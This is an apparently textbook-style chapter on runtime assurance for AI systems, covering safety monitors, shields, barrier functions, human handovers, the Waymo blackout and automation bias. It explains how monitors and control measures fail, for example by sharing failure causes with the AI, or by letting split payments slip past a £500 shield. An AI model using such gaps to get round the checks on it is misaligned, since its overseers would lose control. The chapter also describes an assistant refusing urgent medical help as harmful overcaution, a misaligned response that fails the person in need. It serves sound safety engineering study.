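The switch must happen while the backup can still keep the system in its safe set, *S*. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything, so its state is acceptable (in *A*), but it is not in *S* because no brakes could stop it in time. For a Simplex system, *S* contains only the states from which its particular backup can keep the system in *A*, so *S* might be larger or smaller with a different backup.

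*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in this form:

- command sent = the complex controller's command, if the predicted next state is in *S*
- command sent = the backup's command otherwise

The rule has to use a prediction because the backup may be unable to help once the system has left *S*.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup can brake at 6 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the alarm and the start of braking. With speed *v*, delay *τ* and braking rate *b*, the distance it needs is:

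*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

An alarm 40 metres from the obstacle is too late, even though the road immediately ahead of the car is still clear. The car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and cannot stop in the remaining 30, so it hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

The half second has to cover the sensors, the monitor, the switch and the build-up of pressure in the brakes. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car may travel another 2 metres between checks, so the threshold must rise to about 45 metres. If the monitor were a model that needed 5 seconds to respond, the car would need 133 metres. The distance also depends on the braking rate. On a wet road that allowed only 3 m/s², the car would need 77 metres even with the half-second delay, so an alarm distance that works on a dry test track could be much too short in rain.

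### Computing the boundary

For a car and a wall, a school physics formula gives the boundary of *S*. Systems with more variables need other methods.

Reachability analysis starts with the states that count as failures, such as a collision, and works backwards to find every earlier state from which no available command can prevent one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a version of this analysis, also assumes the worst disturbance that the designers consider possible, such as the strongest gust of wind. The remaining states form the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. The analysis becomes harder to compute as variables are added. A table with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 entries for two variables, such as distance and speed, but a trillion for six.

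Instead of using the table, a system can simulate the backup manoeuvre from its current state at every step. Hobbs and colleagues require the simulated path to stay in *A* and end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. This approach works better in changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

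A control barrier function turns the boundary into a limit on each command. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. They then allow only commands *u* that satisfy this inequality:

d*h*(*x*, *u*)/d*t* ≥ −*γh*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and *γ* is a positive constant that engineers choose. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there. This works only if there is always an available command that satisfies the inequality.

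For the car, ignoring the delay, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance: *h* = *d* − *v*²/12. The inequality then limits the acceleration *a* to 6 × (*γh*/*v* − 1). With *γ* = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | +4 m/s² |
| 73 m | 0 (it may hold its speed) |
| 60 m | −2 m/s² (gentle braking) |
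| 33 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter based on this inequality sends the allowed command closest to the one the AI chose. It therefore starts with small corrections, whereas a Simplex system leaves the AI in full control until the backup takes over.

Shielding applies the same idea to systems that engineers can describe as a finite list of states. For example, a warehouse robot must never run out of power away from its charger. A program marks every state with a flat battery as unsafe. It then marks any state from which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. During operation, the shield blocks actions that could lead to a marked state. If the charger is three moves away and the battery has power for three moves, the shield allows only moves towards the charger. Researchers also use shields during reinforcement learning, in which a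 system learns by trial and error, so that the system does not have to learn from real accidents.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) compares the drawbacks of the two main architectures, safety filters and Simplex systems. Safety filters can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. A Simplex system confines the AI to the region from which engineers have proved that the backup works, even if the backup would in fact work from a larger one. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by giving a mobile robot several backups and working out during operation which region is safe in the current context. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

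### The cost of switching too readily

Moving the car's alarm from 43 metres to 80 would provide a comfortable margin, but the backup would take over much more often. Each takeover carries the risks of an unnecessary stop, and people tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

Assumptions about other road users can matter more than the margin. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 20 m/s is 40 metres behind the car in front. If the monitor allows for that car stopping dead at any moment, it requires a gap of 43 metres and will brake constantly in ordinary traffic. If it allows only for braking at up to 8 m/s², the car in front needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of about 18 metres is enough. The 8 m/s² limit makes the system usable, but the car in front will decelerate faster than that if it hits a stationary lorry.

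Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the state is safe again. The AI may then immediately repeat the command that caused the switch, and control can pass back and forth many times. A latched system leaves the backup in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a standstill followed by a check of the sensors. This prevents the repeated switching but makes each false alarm more disruptive.

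### A ladder of fallbacks

A single backup has to suit every emergency, whereas Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a graded fallback for robots. An AI model generates up to 16 short candidate sequences of movements. A second learned model predicts the progress and risk of each and ranks them. A shield with no learned parts then rejects any that break fixed rules on matters such as collisions, joint limits and stability. One rule requires the robot to be able to complete its certified stop from wherever the movement leaves it, as the Simplex condition also requires.

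If the shield rejects every suggestion, the robot works through four steps in order until one succeeds:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing briefly to the last position from which the shield allowed some movement.
3. Replan, by generating more suggestions over a shorter time span.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take control remotely.

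Stopping first gives the robot time for the slower steps. This order would not suit an aircraft. The second step is also risky, because someone may have entered a path that was clear a moment ago. The Cruise robotaxi did its worst damage when it moved after stopping.

Zhong and colleagues tested several versions in simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 600 attempts for each version.

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Stuck | Fallback used |
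|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With a simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With learned ranking but no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| With ranking and the full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice with the full shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

They argue that developers should report how often a robot falls back as well as how often it collides, because a robot that never moved would have the lowest collision rate. For example, choosing movements at random behind the shield led to fewer collisions than using the learned ranking without a shield, but the robot completed only about half as many tasks. The fallback rate also helps to explain improvements. Adding the ranking to the shield reduced collisions from 4% to 3% and fallbacks from 11% to 8%, so the robot did not reduce collisions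 by falling back more often.

The evidence for the shield is stronger than the evidence for combining it with the ranking. The drop in collisions from 18% to 4% is far too large to be due to chance, but the full system's lead over ranking alone in completed tasks (62% against 59%) could be due to chance. The best version still collided in 3% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues promise only that the robot will obey the shield's rules, and those rules cannot account for a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses or a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance.

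The shield takes 14 milliseconds, while a complete decision on the robot's own computer takes 590, so the robot does not wait for a late ranking. Without the ranking, it completes fewer tasks, but the shield still applies the same rules.

### Fallbacks from foundation models

These methods work only if engineers first specify the hazards and the safe places. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) notes that reachability analysis and barrier functions require precise models and explicitly defined failure regions, which are not always available in an open environment. For example, a delivery drone's equations of motion do not rule out landing on a burning roof. A foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, can recognise that the roof is dangerous, but it takes seconds to respond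 while the drone is still in flight.

AESOP, a system that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, developed for drones, deals with the delay by combining a fast model, a slow one and a flight planner:

1. A small language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this with embeddings from earlier, uneventful flights and raises an alarm if nothing similar turns up.
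2. The alarm triggers a larger language model, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several preset recoveries to use.
3. While the larger model is working, the planner flies a path from which every recovery on offer is still possible.

The third step distinguishes AESOP from simply asking a language model for help. The planner calculates a path to each recovery area and keeps these paths identical for as long as the larger model might take to respond. In practice the drone usually slows down, which gives the model time. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen area within a fixed time if the larger model meets its deadline and the equations of motion are accurate.

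In all 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the area the model had chosen. A planner that kept recoveries available but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. This is good evidence for planning around the delay, but it does not show that the model chose the right area. In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous anomalies and called for one in 10% of the harmless ones.

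The deadline is also optimistic. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the larger model, but when Sinha and colleagues timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step over an internet connection, it took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would fly about 4 metres in the time allowed and 47 metres in the time GPT-4 took. Even the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they used on a real drone, took 3.1 seconds. Newer models reason much better, but as the video-game tests showed, they can still be slow.

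The fast detector involves a similar trade-off. On simulated driving scenes, the small model that flew on the drone caught 69% of anomalies and took about 0.03 seconds per scene. A model roughly 64 times larger caught 95% but took 0.32 seconds. Both were given a perfect list of the objects in view, which no real camera provides.

AESOP can choose only from recoveries that someone has prepared, whereas FORTRESS, built by Ganai and colleagues, finds new places to go. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text looks for spots that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and stores their coordinates. A language model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. FORTRESS converts each danger into an embedding and sets a threshold using descriptions of scenes known to be safe. If a new scene is closer in meaning to a danger than the threshold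 allows, FORTRESS avoids the area around it, so it can accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

When an alarm sounds, a planner looks for a path to one of the stored places. It assigns a cost *θ*ₖ(*x*) to every point *x* for each danger *k*, including ordinary collisions, and a positive cost means the point is too dangerous. It then tries to minimise the worst cost anywhere along the path:

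minimise, over all feasible paths, the maximum of *θ*ₖ(*x*) over all dangers *k* and all points *x* on the path

If the highest cost on the best path is still positive, the planner tries another destination. Preparation takes about 4 to 16 seconds per query, but on the drone's computer the danger check took 0.011 seconds and the planner took 1.28 seconds. Those two steps are fast enough for a hovering drone, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 26 metres while they ran.

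In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and carried out a safe landing plan more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two other systems, which they had to adapt to the task. AESOP sometimes planned routes to roofs with people or fire engines on them. The other system avoided every object it detected and often found nowhere to land. Neither was designed for this task, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

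The results for recognising danger are less consistent. Ganai and colleagues tried several embedding models on data from a four-legged robot that explored a room under construction. The best caught 82% of the dangerous scenes and accepted 98% of the safe ones. Another, which had done well on written scenarios about cars, caught only 51% of the dangerous scenes in the room. A developer would need test data from the setting to know which model to use, but would not have such data for an unfamiliar one. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and it keeps a fixed distance from each danger, which may be too little if the danger is moving.

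### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The most persuasive field evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter aircraft. The pilot fills the role of the complex controller. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called on the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A fallback that depended on the student or the instructor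 would have failed.

Before the system existed, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in such crashes between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one may just be older. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but this is a stated capability, not a rate observed in service.

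The saves are evidence for the system, particularly when the pilot was unconscious and could not have recovered alone. But a count of saves leaves out how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act, and both matter to pilots who fly close to the ground on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, says the system is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it.

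Ground collision avoidance is unusually well suited to runtime assurance because the ground does not move, maps record its height, and the same manoeuvre is right in nearly every case. Few AI systems have all these advantages.

### When the assumptions fail

Runtime assurance relies on the system's estimate of its own state being correct. If the car from the timing example measures its speed as 20 m/s when it is travelling at 21, an alarm at 43.3 metres, which should be just in time, leads to a collision at about 25 km/h. Engineers can allow for a measurement error only if they know its size. They do so by making the car start braking earlier, which also causes more unnecessary braking.

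The monitor also has to be independent of the component it checks. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, but separate software is not enough if both depend on the same camera. If the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its output will judge the road safe even when the monitor itself is working correctly. In the Cruise crash, the wheel-slip signal cut the dragging short because it did not depend on recognising the woman.

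A monitor can lose most of its benefit when it and the AI fail for the same reasons. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 trips, and its monitor misses one such error in 100. If these failures are independent, an error gets through once in 100,000 trips. But if half of the AI's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, an error gets through about once in 2,000 trips. Using one language model to check another carries this risk when both learned from similar data.

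Verification of the backup applies only to the machine the engineers assumed. If worn brakes reduce the car's braking from 6 m/s² to 4, it needs 60 metres to stop instead of 43, and the original switching rule is wrong even though the software works perfectly. A backup can also depend on the part that has just failed, as when a pullover manoeuvre needs the damaged sensors. Because the backup rarely runs, such a problem may go unnoticed until an emergency.

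Finally, someone has to be able to define the hazard. This is at least partly possible for the insulin assistant, because the monitor can check whether glucose is predicted to fall below 3.9 mmol/L and, if so, stop the pump in time. The prediction may be wrong, but everyone agrees on what the monitor should detect.

An open-ended assistant usually has no equivalent of that threshold. Suppose a small charity uses an assistant to manage its email and accounts, and somebody asks it to send the list of donors to an accountant. This may be routine or a serious breach of privacy, depending on whether the address is genuine, what the donors agreed to and whether the accountant needs their names. No barrier function like the car's can represent all this, because nobody can list every relevant fact or measure how close the assistant is to causing harm.

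Designers can still write down parts of the hazard. A shield could reliably block any payment above £500, but ten payments of £499 would get through, and a rule against those might block the charity's ordinary bills. Timing is also a problem. A car approaches an obstacle gradually, so a monitor can act while there is still room to stop. But an email to the wrong person does harm as soon as it is sent, so the monitor has to judge it correctly beforehand.

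The assistant may also lack a suitable backup. Sha's slow sorting program produces the same list as the fast one, only later, but no simple, verified program can give safe advice about a donor's privacy, even slowly. The charity could have another language model review each email before sending it, much as FORTRESS uses learned models to recognise dangers that nobody has expressed as an equation. That would probably catch some mistakes that fixed rules miss. But nobody can fully verify the reviewer either, so the charity would have to measure its error rate instead of relying on a proof.

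## Handing over to a person

As a last resort, Zhong and colleagues' robot asks a person to take control. For an open-ended assistant, a person may be the only fallback. But a handover helps only if that person can do better than the machine.

### What the person needs

A person serving as a fallback needs notice, time, an accurate picture of the situation, skill and authority. Suppose the insulin assistant detects a conflict between its sensor readings and the patient's record and alerts the night nurse. The alarm has to reach the nurse and stand out from the other alarms on the ward. The nurse then has to get to the bed, work out what is happening and change the dose before the patient's glucose falls too far. To do this, the nurse must know how much insulin the pump has already delivered, be able to calculate a dose by hand, and have permission to override the pump without waking a doctor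 first.

A skilled nurse who hears the alarm too late cannot help, and neither can one who arrives in time but finds the pump locked.

### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples mostly from industrial plants, that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest parts, and the operator has to do them rarely and at short notice.

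Skills fade without practice, so a once-skilled operator may be a beginner again when the plant next needs manual control. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine work does. Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors will never have learned. Similarly, nurses who train after the assistant arrives may not know how to set an insulin dose as today's nurses do.

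An operator who only watches a process also understands its state less well than one who controls it by hand, and has to work out after the alarm what it has been doing and where it is heading. Automation can also hide a developing problem. If the tube from the pump is partly blocked, the assistant might keep raising the dose to compensate, and the nurse would see normal glucose readings until the tube was completely blocked. Bainbridge cites laboratory evidence that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

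The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Simulators help, and airlines use them extensively, but operators can only use them to rehearse failures that somebody has thought of.

### How long a takeover takes

Driving researchers have measured handovers more often than anyone else. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request until the driver first brakes, steers or otherwise intervenes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road,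 and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, so short takeover times partly reflect how little time the experimenters allowed. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take over when they felt ready, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. At that pace, 5 seconds would have been too short for more than half of the drivers who had been reading.

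Drivers still need time to steady their steering after they take the controls. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds after automation handed back control. At motorway speed, a car travels a long way in that time.

| Measure | Time | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover across 129 studies | 2.7 s | 82 m |
| Slowest unhurried takeover | 25.7 s | 771 m |
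| Steady steering after a takeover | 35–40 s | 1,050–1,200 m |

In the earlier example of a car that loses power beside 200 metres of hard shoulder, even the average driver would react too late to stop on it. Most takeover studies use simulators and people who know they are in an experiment, so a driver who has done nothing for two hours on a real motorway may well react more slowly.

### The San Francisco blackout

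A driverless taxi may still depend on a person elsewhere. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco in late 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote assistant, who does not take control of the car.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later. But sometimes a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. The requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood at intersections and in traffic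 lanes.

The timeline below combines the account that Waymo (2026) filed with the state regulator, the power company's times as reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 pm | The power company begins to experience a "significant outage" |
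| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| about 3 pm | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, and 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| about 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
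| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The blocked street at the substation shows that the cars were already causing some problems by then, though not necessarily because of a signal.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), an account of a city hearing, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since there were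 only 829 cars.

Waymo's figures and the city's are both inexact measures of the disruption. Waymo points out that its total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. The city identified 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Seven of the incidents blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle waited 41 minutes.

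The hotline for emergency services failed in much the same way as remote assistance. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Firefighters who find a car in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker. They move the car themselves only if the company cannot do so remotely and releases control, so they may have the time and skill to move it but lack the authority until the company gives it to them.

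Axios reported that several experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith added that the cars might have rejected whatever the assistants suggested, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning more requests than its staff could handle. The backlog Waymo later described supports this last possibility at least in part. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, answering requests in order of arrival may not clear the street, because the car at the front has to move first.

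In effect, the cars' fallback was to wait where they were. Waiting is acceptable for the few seconds a reply normally takes, but stopping in an intersection for several minutes is a poor mitigated risk condition.

### A queue that grows

Waymo has not published its staffing or the number of requests, but invented figures can show how quickly such a system gets into trouble. Suppose 20 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so that together they clear 40 a minute. As long as fewer than 40 arrive, most cars get an answer almost at once. If 60 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute:

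- requests waiting = (60 − 40) × 30 minutes = 600
- wait for a new request = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

A 50% overload has increased the delay from seconds to a quarter of an hour. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the assistants need another half hour to clear the backlog. This may be one reason reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

Emergencies can also make each request harder to answer. If the assistants need 45 seconds instead of 30, they clear fewer than 27 requests a minute. After half an hour, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 37.5 minutes for an assistant.

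Averages from normal days do not show this. Suppose each car in a fleet of 900 requests help once every 100 minutes. That makes nine requests a minute, which keeps four or five assistants busy. If the cars run into difficulty independently, there will practically never be more than 40 requests in a minute, and a staff of 20 seems excessive. In a blackout, their difficulties are no longer independent, because every car encounters unlit traffic signals. If each car then requests help every 15 minutes, the total is 60 requests a minute.

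A queue in a fleet this size would stop growing before it reached 600, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It would level off with 300 cars stopped in the road, since the 600 still moving would send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can clear.

The same thing can happen wherever many copies of a system share one human fallback. If a hospital's network fails and 40 insulin assistants lose access to their patients' records, all of them may call the same two nurses within a minute. Each assistant would be behaving correctly, and if it were tested alone, a nurse would arrive promptly. Designers therefore have to plan enough human help for the largest event that could affect every copy at once, or make sure each copy can wait safely without help.

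### Changes after the blackout

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests. It explained that the confirmation rule was an early-deployment precaution that had worked during smaller outages. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. According to SFCTA, Waymo also introduced a form of triage and gave its hotline staff more training.

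Reducing requests is sensible, because extra assistants would be idle on most days. But each confirmation was also a check, and without that check a car that misjudges a dark intersection will enter it. The effect on street safety depends on how often the assistants caught such mistakes, which Waymo has not published. At the hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to say how many remote operators it has per car or how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

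The new measures are also specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for new standards, and that the manual overrides for emergency services reportedly "did not work as designed" that day. Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis away from major events could sometimes work in the short term but not permanently, because people such as hospital staff still have to travel.

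A California regulator was looking into the stalled cars within days of the blackout, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) later approved Waymo's expansion, after staff had requested the company's procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions, but it did not establish what had gone wrong. San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout, but staff ruled its objections out of scope and left road safety to the Department of Motor Vehicles. That department restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, but over separate incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The public explanation of the blackout failures therefore still comes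 mainly from Waymo.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. The queue arithmetic supports the city's position, because the overload appears only at scale and a company can't discover it by testing cars one at a time.

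### Relying too much on advice

A person who has been involved all along can also fail as a fallback. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead someone to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Frequent false alarms produce the opposite problem, distrust, and the same nurse might ignore the assistant's alarms but accept its doses.

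Suppose the assistant recommends a wrong dose once in 100 cases, and a nurse who examines a recommendation closely catches nine out of ten such errors. The hospital might expect one wrong dose in 1,000 cases to reach a patient, which assumes that the nurse examines every recommendation closely. If the nurse examines only one in five, about eight will get through. The nurse is more likely to skip checks when the assistant has a good record, because close checking nearly always finds no error.

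*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. Doctors who were given correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

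This is good evidence that trained doctors do not reliably filter out bad advice, but it does not show that they would have done better without advice, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Diagnosing written cases also differs from treating patients, who can be examined again.

One possible defence is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes time, though, and organisations often introduce decision support to save time.

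### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. They hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

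How much the software contributed is disputed. Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Other US sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

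Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. But a human decision does not rule out automation bias, which is a failure of human judgement.

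The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what role the software played. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, over-reliance on AI remains an allegation by unnamed officials.

Any other cause of the error would be hard to separate from the outdated records. Semafor notes that reviewers who had only old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Even a careful reviewer might have approved it, because the human check relied on the same data as the recommendation. Evidence that could have exposed the error was available. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*,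 citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note was missed and that the military's systems did not share information.

Speed may have made such a check less likely. Maven reportedly cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on each one, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared targets earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often caused such deaths before AI, and that AI can speed up the same kind of error. A rule that blocked any target whose records nobody had recently re-verified would have addressed this weakness without relying on a hurried reviewer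 to suspect a problem.

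## Safe failure in language-model assistants

A tired nurse or a hurried analyst may approve bad advice, so an assistant's behaviour matters a lot when a request is unclear or a task starts to go wrong. An assistant built on a language model has no response that is safe in every case, whereas a self-driving car can usually stop at the side of the road when its software has low confidence.

### Why doing nothing is not a safe state

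Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her father has collapsed and is not breathing. If the assistant replies that it cannot give medical advice, it has failed her. Two lines telling her to call an ambulance and start chest compressions would be much safer. The same refusal would do little harm to a student revising for a first-aid exam.

Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose an assistant is moving a clinic's 400 appointments to a new calendar. It deletes the old entries and has written 150 new ones when someone stops it, leaving 250 patients without an appointment. As with the ventilator, the calendar has to be in a safe state, not the program that edits it. In the earlier notation, the first and last states of a task can both lie in the safe set *S* while the states between them lie outside it.

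### One request and eight responses

An assistant that is unsure can abstain, ask, answer with stated limits, narrow the scope of the task, inspect without changing anything, undo, escalate or stop. A hypothetical case shows when each of these is safe.

A hospital's records system failed at 2 am, and the wards are saving their notes to a backup server. Its disk has 12 GB left and is filling at 0.2 GB a minute, so in an hour the wards will be unable to save anything. A technician tells the assistant to "clear the old exports, we need the space" and turns to another problem. Two folders fit that description. *exports_old* holds 180 GB, and apparently nobody has changed or used it for 14 months. *exports/old* holds 150 GB, and the wards have been reading medication lists from it since the outage began. A second disk, approved for patient data, has plenty of room.

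| Response | On the hospital server | Safe when |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Delete nothing and report the ambiguity | Someone else can act before the disk fills |
| Ask | "Do you mean *exports_old* or *exports/old*?" | An answer will come in time |
| Answer with stated limits | Tell the technician which folder looks unused and what the assistant could not check | A person will make the decision and understands the limits |
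| Narrow the scope | Delete only files in *exports_old* that have identical copies in the archive | The smaller task is harmless whichever folder the technician meant |
| Inspect | List sizes, dates and files in use | Looking is quick and really changes nothing |
| Undo | Copy deleted files back from the second disk | The copy is complete and nobody has acted on the gap |
| Escalate | Page the database administrator on duty | That person is reachable and knows more or has more authority |
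| Stop | Halt a copy or a deletion partway | The half-finished state is harmless |

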